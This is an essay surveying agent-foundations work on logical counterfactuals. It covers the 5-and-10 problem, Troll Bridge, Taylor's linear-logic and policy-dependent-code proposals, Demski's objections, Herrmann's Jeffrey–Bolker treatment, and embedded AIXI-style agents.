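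Random exploration doesn't help, because randomness is also a dumb reason to cross. *Troll Bridge* treats exploration as closely related to the chicken rule, since both make the agent do things it would otherwise be sure not to do. If the troll punishes exploration too, a similar proof works. A logical inductor that explores might cross safely many times, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops crossing.

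An agent that explores but doesn't reason about proofs can also fail to cross, if it expects the worst and the troll punishes each exploratory crossing. According to *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, this failure is less serious because it depends on the agent's low initial expectations. An agent of this kind crosses if it starts out optimistic, whereas an agent that finds the proof doesn't cross, however optimistic it was.

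One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane. In an earlier version, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is best, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. To prove that crossing is safe, the agent would have to prove that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can do, so it shouldn't cross. *Troll Bridge* accepts that not crossing is reasonable for that agent, which can act only on proofs and can't weigh risks. It objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have exploded.

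The reply compares stepping onto the bridge to a move in chess. You have to work out what a move leads to before you decide that only a mad player would make it. Otherwise you might reject a good move for looking mad when your rejecting it is the only reason it looks that way. Another reader argued that someone who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge may well infer that its reasoning has broken down, but that the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to step.

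The chess comparison is persuasive, but it describes what a good counterfactual should leave out without explaining how to construct one. Designers can't just drop the chicken rule, because ordinary spurious proofs would come back, and those are much more common than problems with a troll. *Troll Bridge* leaves open whether the answer is a full theory of logical counterfactuals or whether some problems are too hard for any agent that reasons about itself. If Taylor's agent adopts the chicken rule, as her note suggests, it will take the 10 from an ordinary table but the 5 from the table with the troll.

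## How can both options be represented when the program permits only one?

Suppose a robot learns that it is a robot and reads its own source code, which Taylor calls A. The robot believes it can take either bill, and it takes the 10. Later it simulates A on everything it had observed before the choice, and the simulation returns "pick up the 10". The robot still remembers believing that it could have taken the 5, and it wants its present beliefs to agree with that memory.

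If the agent could have taken the 5, there should be a possible world in which it does, with the same physical laws and the same code. In that world, A returns "pick up the 5". But anyone who runs A on the same inputs gets "pick up the 10", so that world contains a contradiction. Taylor calls such a world a *logical counterfactual*. She thinks nobody has given a good account of these worlds and in a sense nobody can, because reasoning about one has to stop before it reaches the contradiction.

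One commenter objected that people think about hypothetical cases all the time. The commenter argued that the contradiction appears only if you mix the hypothetical case with the facts, so the hypothetical case should be kept separate, in a sandbox. Taylor replied that the contradiction is already inside the sandbox, because the sandbox contains A, and A's output follows from A alone. She is right about a robot that knows its code. People don't have that kind of knowledge about themselves, which may be why they can so easily imagine taking the other bill.

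Taylor's case starts from a memory, but the difficulty matters more before the choice, when the robot still has to compare the bills. She considered two ways to do without such worlds.

### No fact about the other bill

According to *counterfactual nonrealism*, there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had taken the 5. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it gets. Before the robot acts, both choices are possible as far as it knows. It can work out what must follow if it takes each bill, and choose the action with the best guaranteed result. This "if" is the material conditional. Taylor describes this method as basically the approach of her rule for the two bills, so it is vulnerable to the same self-fulfilling proofs.

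These conditionals stop being useful once the robot has worked out that A returns "pick up the 10", because every statement that begins "if I take the 5" is then true. The same goes for anyone else who can compute A's output. Suppose an auditor with a fast computer examines an agent that took the 5. The auditor knows that the agent's code returns "pick up the 5", so it is true for the auditor that if the agent took the 10, it got 10, and also that if it took the 10, it got nothing. The auditor can't use either statement to show that the choice was a mistake, though it plainly was one. Taylor calls this the problem of *global accounting*. The auditor's conditionals are useless even though the auditor knows more than the agent did. This counts against one commenter's view that there is no serious relativism here, since whoever knows more is more nearly right.

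Demski doubted that a nonrealist should use material conditionals at all. His worry concerns agents that choose a policy before they observe anything, and a version with the bills shows how it arises. Suppose that the bills appear with probability one half. If they don't, the agent receives 12 for nothing. The agent is 99 per cent sure that it would take the 10 if the bills appeared, and it rates each policy by assuming that the matching conditional is true:

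- Assuming "if the bills appear, I take the 10", it expects (0.5 × 12 + 0.495 × 10) / 0.995, or about 11.01.
- Assuming "if the bills appear, I take the 5", it expects (0.5 × 12 + 0.005 × 5) / 0.505, or about 11.93.

The policy of taking the 5 looks better because the agent hardly ever takes the 5. When the conditional about the 5 is true, it is usually because no bills appeared, and in that case the agent gets 12.

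Taylor replied that an agent deciding what to do with the bills should already have taken into account that they are there. The conditional is then equivalent to "I take the 5", and the two values are 5 and 10. Demski agreed that this avoids the problem, but still took the case as a sign that the material conditional is the wrong thing to assume. He prefers conditional probabilities that the agent treats as basic rather than computing as ratios, and claims that an agent using them could handle both the two bills and the troll's bridge. He did not give a procedure for choosing these probabilities, so they could still be absurd.

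### A logic in which choices use things up

Taylor later gave nonrealism a more exact form using *linear logic*. Ordinary logic lets you use a premise as often as you like, but in linear logic, using a premise consumes it. Taylor writes `$1 → CandyBar` for a vending machine that exchanges a dollar for a candy bar. If the machine also offers `$1 → Gumball`, a customer with one dollar can have either item but not both, because buying one uses up the dollar. The $5 and $10 bills work the same way, since taking one means leaving the other.

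For the plain problem, she needs a resource `Start` for standing at the table, a resource `End` for having finished, and two rules. The symbol ⊗ means you have both things together.

- TakeFive: `Start → End ⊗ $5`
- TakeTen: `Start → End ⊗ $10`

The agent tries to prove `Start → End ⊗ $X` for the largest X it can. Its best proof uses TakeTen and gives X = 10. A proof in this system is also a plan, because each rule in the proof corresponds to something the agent does.

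To naturalise the problem, Taylor adds a machine M. She writes `Ret(M, "Five")` for the statement that M eventually returns "Five". Each action now also yields a token that records it, and two further rules link the tokens to M:

- TakeFive: `Start → End ⊗ $5 ⊗ ITookFive`
- TakeTen: `Start → End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen`
- MachineFive: `ITookFive → Ret(M, "Five")`
- MachineTen: `ITookTen → Ret(M, "Ten")`

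The tokens and the statements about M are ordinary propositions, so the agent can copy them or throw them away. MachineFive and MachineTen express the belief "my source code is M". They do the work of the matching premises in her earlier derivation, except that M's output takes the place of C's signal. A full proof for the 10 runs as follows:

1. The agent has `Start`.
2. It applies TakeTen, which uses up `Start`, and has `End ⊗ $10 ⊗ ITookTen`.
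3. It applies MachineTen to the token and obtains `Ret(M, "Ten")`.
4. It now has 10 dollars and knows that M returns "Ten".

The agent can't do step 3 first, because MachineTen needs the token `ITookTen`, which only TakeTen supplies. By the time the agent knows what M returns, `Start` is gone and it can no longer take the 5. An agent that knew M's output earlier could take the other bill and produce a contradiction. If M never halts, the agent never takes either bill and never learns of an output, which is also consistent.

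Taylor uses this to explain how counterfactuals both do and don't exist. A statement about what happens if the agent takes the 5 would use up `Start`, as would one about the 10, and there is only one `Start`. So the logic doesn't contain a pair of facts about the two bills. But a proof can use either rule, and both proofs are valid. Taylor compares the logic to a territory and the proof system to a map, which may show more routes than anyone will travel. Her claim about the logic is perhaps slightly too strong. Linear logic also has a connective, usually written &, for offering two options of which you may take only one. From `Start`, the agent can prove `(End ⊗ $5) & (End ⊗ $10)`, which is a single fact about both options.

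The linear logic model doesn't cover a computer like C, which has to send a signal to the motor by time *t*. Taylor notes that the model would fail if M ran for only a fixed number of steps before it had to answer, because the agent could then run M for that many steps and find out its own action in advance. This couldn't happen in her earlier argument about simulation, because C reached step *t* before any simulation of C did. In the linear logic model, the steps of a proof take no time, so nothing prevents it.

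Demski asked what linear logic added that another method couldn't. He observed that Taylor used the familiar remedy for spurious proofs, which were the main point of the 5-and-10 problem. He had heard more radical suggestions, in which an agent could use the fact of its own action only once and so could never build the self-referential argument. But he suspected that this restriction would cause harm in cases like Newcomb's problem, where "my program takes one box" has to hold both in the predictor's reasoning and at the boxes. If the agent could use that fact only once, the connection between the two would break. Taylor avoids this by letting the agent copy facts about M, but Demski thought this left her using linear logic only to describe the situation.

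Taylor answered that the two bills are a real problem even without spurious proofs. Causal and evidential theory have known difficulties with them, and nobody has stated the timeless and updateless theories precisely enough. Her agent needs no infinite search, unlike agents that search for proofs about their own code, and it handles several decisions in a row more elegantly. It also works if it doesn't know its source code, although it then can't use what follows from the code. She also said that each rule in her model has an obvious meaning, whereas it is unclear why material conditionals are the right thing for a proof-searching agent to look for.

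Her last point is her best. The rules for taking the bills come from what the bills are, so the agent has no reason to infer the value of the 5 from the fact that it won't take it. Demski is still right that linearity contributes fairly little. It guarantees that the agent takes only one bill, which nobody had doubted. The agent acts before it learns about M because of how Taylor wrote the rules for M.

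### A different choice, different code

Taylor's other approach is to let the code vary. A program can implement only one policy. If the robot had taken the 5 after reading that its code was A, its policy would have differed from the one A implements. Its code would then have been some other program, B, so it would not have read "A".

On this view, when the robot asked what would have happened if it had read A and then taken the 5, it wrongly assumed that it would have read A whatever it did next. With *policy-dependent source code*, what an agent reads about its code depends on its whole policy, including the action it takes after reading, whereas we usually assume that what an agent sees depends only on what it has already done. One commenter compared the code to the predictor in Newcomb's problem, and Taylor agreed that learning "my source code is A" is quite similar to learning "a predictor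 expects me to do whatever A returns". When the agent considers another policy, it has to imagine a different program, just as an agent in Newcomb's problem has to imagine a different prediction.

For the two bills, the agent compares a world where its code is A, it takes the 10 and it receives 10 with a world where its code is B, it takes the 5 and it receives 5. Neither world contains a contradiction. A proof that A returns "pick up the 5" is also harmless, because the agent would conclude only that if it takes the 10, its code isn't A. Taylor therefore thinks that such an agent doesn't need the chicken rule. Global accounting also becomes easier, because the auditor can say that an agent with better code would have received 10, which is true however much the auditor knows.

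Another commenter described two schools of thought about contradictions like the robot's. Suppose a vase has broken and you ask whether the floor would have been dry if it had not. In the first school, you add "the vase is not broken" to everything you know and look for a way of reasoning that tolerates the contradiction. In the second, you delete "the vase is broken", along with whatever implies it, and then reason normally. The commenter put both of Taylor's proposals in the first school, but policy-dependent code seems to fit better in the second, because the agent gives up "my code is A" before it considers the 5. Somebody still has to decide what else to delete.

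Many programs take the 5, so the agent has to know which one B is. Taylor conceded that her account doesn't determine this, though she said that the choice makes no difference in most decision problems. It makes no difference here if every program that takes the 5 receives 5. One proposal is to change as little as possible and let B be a copy of A that returns the other answer only in this situation. Taylor accepted this as one way of working out the idea. But an exception inserted into the code is a rather stupid reason for an action, and she noted that a troll could punish it.

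Supposing different code also means supposing a different past. If the robot's code had been B, its programmers would have written B, and something must have led them to do so. Demski thought this only pushed the difficulty back a step, to a possible contradiction between the code and the programmers. Taylor replied that you can keep tracing the causes back until you reach different initial conditions, random events or even laws, none of which is logically impossible. She thereby accepts that the past would have been different, which is one of the two options that deterministic worlds seem to leave. Gallow finds that option unattractive. Taylor's agent must think of its environment as a collection of deterministic universes, because its policy is fixed within any one of them.

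### The lucky alternative self

Demski's main objection was that those other universes may be too different to be informative. Suppose the agent faces the 5-and-10 problem repeatedly, with the 10 always on the left and the 5 on the right, and has learned to go left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine having a program that goes right despite this experience. Programs like that might exist mainly in universes where repeated 5-and-10 problems hardly ever occur. The reward on the right might well be 100 in such a universe, so the agent would go right and collect the 5 that is actually there.

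Taylor replied that other approaches have the same trouble. Anyone who keeps the code fixed has to imagine a program that always maximises reward yet chooses the 5, which is stranger than imagining a program that doesn't maximise. If an agent intends to go right on the hundredth turn, it should expect to learn that it isn't a pure maximiser.

Demski thought she had missed his point and gave a more detailed version, with a series of alternative selves that each have a built-in exception. Self number N goes right if it has played for at least N turns and has gone right at most 1/N of the time. The universes that produce such selves are strange, and if one in ten of them offers far higher rewards than the real one, then by about N = 10 there should be a self that lives in a wonderful universe. When the real agent has gone left nine times out of ten, that self is about to go right. Going left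 would prove that the real agent is not that self, so it goes right. It does this whenever it reaches the threshold, so it never learns to go left more than about 90 per cent of the time. With the two bills, it would average 9.50 per turn instead of 10.

Demski admitted that he was being loose about how such an agent would reason. Taylor replied by distinguishing what the agent thinks it wants from the goal its behaviour serves. An agent that considers going right may conclude that going right serves its goal, that it has some other goal, or that it has no consistent goal. If its code is held fixed as a maximiser's, it has to draw the first conclusion, which she called the weirdest. She also noted that the problem resembles the smoking lesion, a standard case of the same kind as the parasite and the kitten, and expected her proposal to have a lot in common with evidential theory. Demski then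 found the approach more plausible but still thought that his example defeated it.

He seems to be right. Taylor's answer explains why the agent should doubt that it is a maximiser when it imagines going right. For the example to work, this doubt only has to be linked to better rewards, and nothing in her proposal rules that out. An agent could avoid the trap if it believed that a 5 dollar bill is worth 5 dollars in every universe, whatever program picks it up. But in harder problems the agent has to learn what its options are worth, so it has no such guarantee.

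Taylor was a nonrealist until shortly before she compared the two proposals. While comparing them, she came to favour policy-dependent code, mainly because it helped with global accounting and with the inconsistency in counterfactual mugging. The linear logic model then moved her back towards nonrealism, although she was still not confident. She had become less worried about global accounting and more worried about the collection of universes. When a reader later asked, she said she still endorsed the linear logic post. She also recommended her comparison of the two proposals, but warned that policy-dependent code works less well than she had thought. She recommended her original account of agency too, though she called it somewhat underspecified or problematic in places.

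### Leaving out what the agent thinks impossible

Both of Taylor's proposals try to let the agent reason about taking the bill it won't take. Another option is to describe the agent's beliefs and preferences without mentioning any action it has ruled out. Herrmann's philosophy dissertation, *Naturalizing Decision Theory* (2023), sets two requirements for an agent that sees itself as part of nature. The agent's model of the world must include everything it reasons about, including its own actions and beliefs (*richness*), and must exclude anything it is certain is false (*austerity*).

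Leonard Savage's theory, the standard one in economics, violates both. In Savage's theory, an act is a function from states of the world to consequences, and the agent has to rank every such function. Ten states and ten consequences give ten billion acts, including some that the agent knows nobody could perform, such as bringing about a nuclear war if and only if it rains. The agent assigns probabilities to states but not to its own acts. The difficulty with the bills appears as soon as we treat the program's output as a state:

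| | Program returns "5" | Program returns "10" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the 5 | 5 | impossible |
| Agent takes the 10 | impossible | 10 |

To rank its acts, the agent would have to put a consequence in each cell, but two of the cells describe something that can't happen.

Herrmann prefers a framework that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed in the 1960s. It has no separate acts, states and consequences. There are only propositions, such as "the bill is genuine" and "I take the 10", along with everything that you can form from them with "not", "and" and "or". The agent has a preference ordering over all of these except the contradiction. One central axiom, *averaging*, requires that "A or B" rank between A and B if the two exclude each other. If the ordering satisfies this and some further conditions, there are a probability P and a measure *v*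 such that the agent prefers propositions with a higher value of

U(A) = *v*(A) / P(A).

Here *v*(A) is the sum of the values of the ways A could be true, each weighted by its probability. P is above zero for every proposition in the model except the contradiction, so dividing by P(A) is always defined for them. The impossible cells in Savage's table don't appear in this model.

Suppose that the 10 may be a forgery worth nothing, and that a friend may warn the agent before it chooses. It will take the 5 if it gets a warning and the 10 if it doesn't. It considers three situations possible:

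| Situation | Probability | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 10 is genuine | 0.90 | the 10 | 10 |
| The 10 is forged, no warning | 0.05 | the 10 | 0 |
| The 10 is forged, warning | 0.05 | the 5 | 5 |

The agent's probability of taking the 10 is 0.95, with *v* = 9, so U is about 9.47. Its probability of taking the 5 is 0.05, with *v* = 0.25, so U is 5. "I take one of the bills" has a value of 9.25, which lies between them as averaging requires. Nothing in the calculation is incoherent, and the agent needs no claim about what would have happened contrary to fact. (Strictly, Jeffrey and Bolker require that the agent be able to divide every proposition further, so each row stands for many more detailed situations.)

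Now suppose that the time for warnings has passed without one, and the agent is certain that it will take the 10. "I take the 5" no longer describes anything possible, so it drops out of the model and has no value, not even 0/0. The agent can't infer that taking the 5 would bring a million, or even that it would bring 5. Following the philosopher Brian Skyrms, Herrmann says that there is then no decision problem.

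The choice has to come from what happened earlier, and Jeffrey's framework doesn't specify which propositions are up to the agent. Herrmann adds a test for this, called *desirability tracking*. In its strongest form, a set of alternatives passes only if, for each alternative, the agent might learn something that makes it the most desirable and also makes the agent certain to choose it. Learning nothing further counts too, which covers whatever the agent does by default. The choice between the two bills passes. When the 10 is forged, taking it brings 0 and taking the 5 brings 5, and a warning raises the probability of taking the 5 to 1. With no warning, taking the 10 is more desirable and its probability goes to 1. Whether it rains tomorrow fails the test, because learning something that makes rain more desirable doesn't make rain more likely.

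An agent's preferences alone don't determine exactly how sure it is of its choice. By Bolker's results, an agent that gives each bill a probability of 0.5 can have the same preference ordering as one that gives the 10 a probability of 0.55, if their utilities differ suitably. But every probability function that fits the ordering gives each proposition in the model a probability above zero, so the choice of function doesn't change which propositions count as possible.

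Herrmann counts a world as possible if the agent considers it possible, even when logic rules it out. A robot that knows its source code can therefore include both outputs in its model until it has worked out what A returns, and the result of the computation is one more thing that it might learn. This is close to nonrealism, with probabilities in place of material conditionals. In a footnote, Herrmann considers telling a friend that she made the wrong move in a board game. He takes the remark to point out a fact that would have changed her ranking, so that she can choose better next time. The remark needn't imply that she could have moved differently. The auditor could similarly tell the agent that took the 5 what it had overlooked.

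Under this treatment, the agent is never certain of its action while still able to do otherwise. Joyce and Alan Hájek want to allow both at once. For example, Hájek says you can be certain you will choose the red wine and still be able to choose the white. Herrmann objects that this gives the agent a power that its own theory of the world doesn't include. He thinks Levi and Spohn make the opposite mistake by removing the agent's actions from its beliefs. He accepts that his agents may be what Levi called "rational automata", which can predict their own choices, and says that naturalism may require accepting this.

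A more practical problem is that the agent may become certain of its action before it compares the bills. In the original problem, the agent knows from the start what both bills are worth. If it also knows how it chooses, and has no computation left to finish, it is certain of its action at once and never has a model with both bills in it. This is harmless if it is certain it will take the 10. But an agent that is certain it will take the 5 has an equally coherent model, in which "I take the 5" is the only possibility and nothing better appears. Herrmann assumes an agent that considers itself rational and becomes certain only after comparing how desirable the options are, but the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms don't enforce that order. They prevent absurd beliefs about the other bill by allowing no beliefs about it, so an agent that has settled on the wrong bill gets no sign of its mistake.

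### Agents that may never be certain

Some recent work keeps every action in the agent's model and doesn't let the agent be certain which one it will take. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that predict their own actions along with what they observe. Each of an agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, which generates both the agent's actions and the responses to them. The agent combines its hypotheses to predict what follows each action, then takes the action with the best predicted outcome. To keep all these predictions defined, the theory requires a *grain of uncertainty*, meaning that every possible history must have a probability above zero. Meulemans and colleagues note that this is easy to arrange by giving some weight to a universe in which everything happens at random.

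AIXI, Hutter's ideal learner, models only its surroundings. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines joint AIXI, a version that predicts actions and observations together but still selects the actions itself. Meulemans and colleagues report that joint AIXI isn't among the hypotheses it considers, so its beliefs about its own behaviour can't be exactly right. They fix this with an idealised oracle that lets an agent's hypotheses include agents like itself.

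Even with the small amount of uncertainty or the repair, the agent can still mispredict the payoff of the bill it rarely takes. Suppose an agent has only two hypotheses. In the ordinary universe, with weight 0.99, it always takes the 5 and receives 5. In the odd universe, with weight 0.01, it picks a bill at random, and the 5 pays 5 while the 10 pays nothing. The agent takes the 10 with probability 0.005, so its expected payoff given that it takes the 10 is well defined. But it takes the 10 only in the odd universe, so it expects the 10 to pay nothing and takes the 5.

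This is the reverse of Demski's lucky self, an unlucky self that deters the agent from taking the 10. Experience doesn't help much. Each time the agent takes the 5, the odd universe loses about half its weight, because that universe gave the action a probability of only one half. The probability of taking the 10 shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the expected reward for taking the 10 remains exactly 0. If the agent also considered universes in which it sometimes takes the 10 and receives 10, the answer would depend on how much weight those universes had. Meulemans and colleagues show that their agents' predictions become accurate if the true universe is among the agents' hypotheses, but that result covers only what the agents go on to observe, and this agent never observes what the 10 pays.

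The paper mentions a causal alternative, in which an agent revises its beliefs about universes when it observes something but not when it acts. The ordinary universe would then keep its weight of 0.99 while the agent considered taking the 10. That universe would also have to include a reward for taking the 10, although the agent never does so there, and that reward is the counterfactual the robot was looking for.
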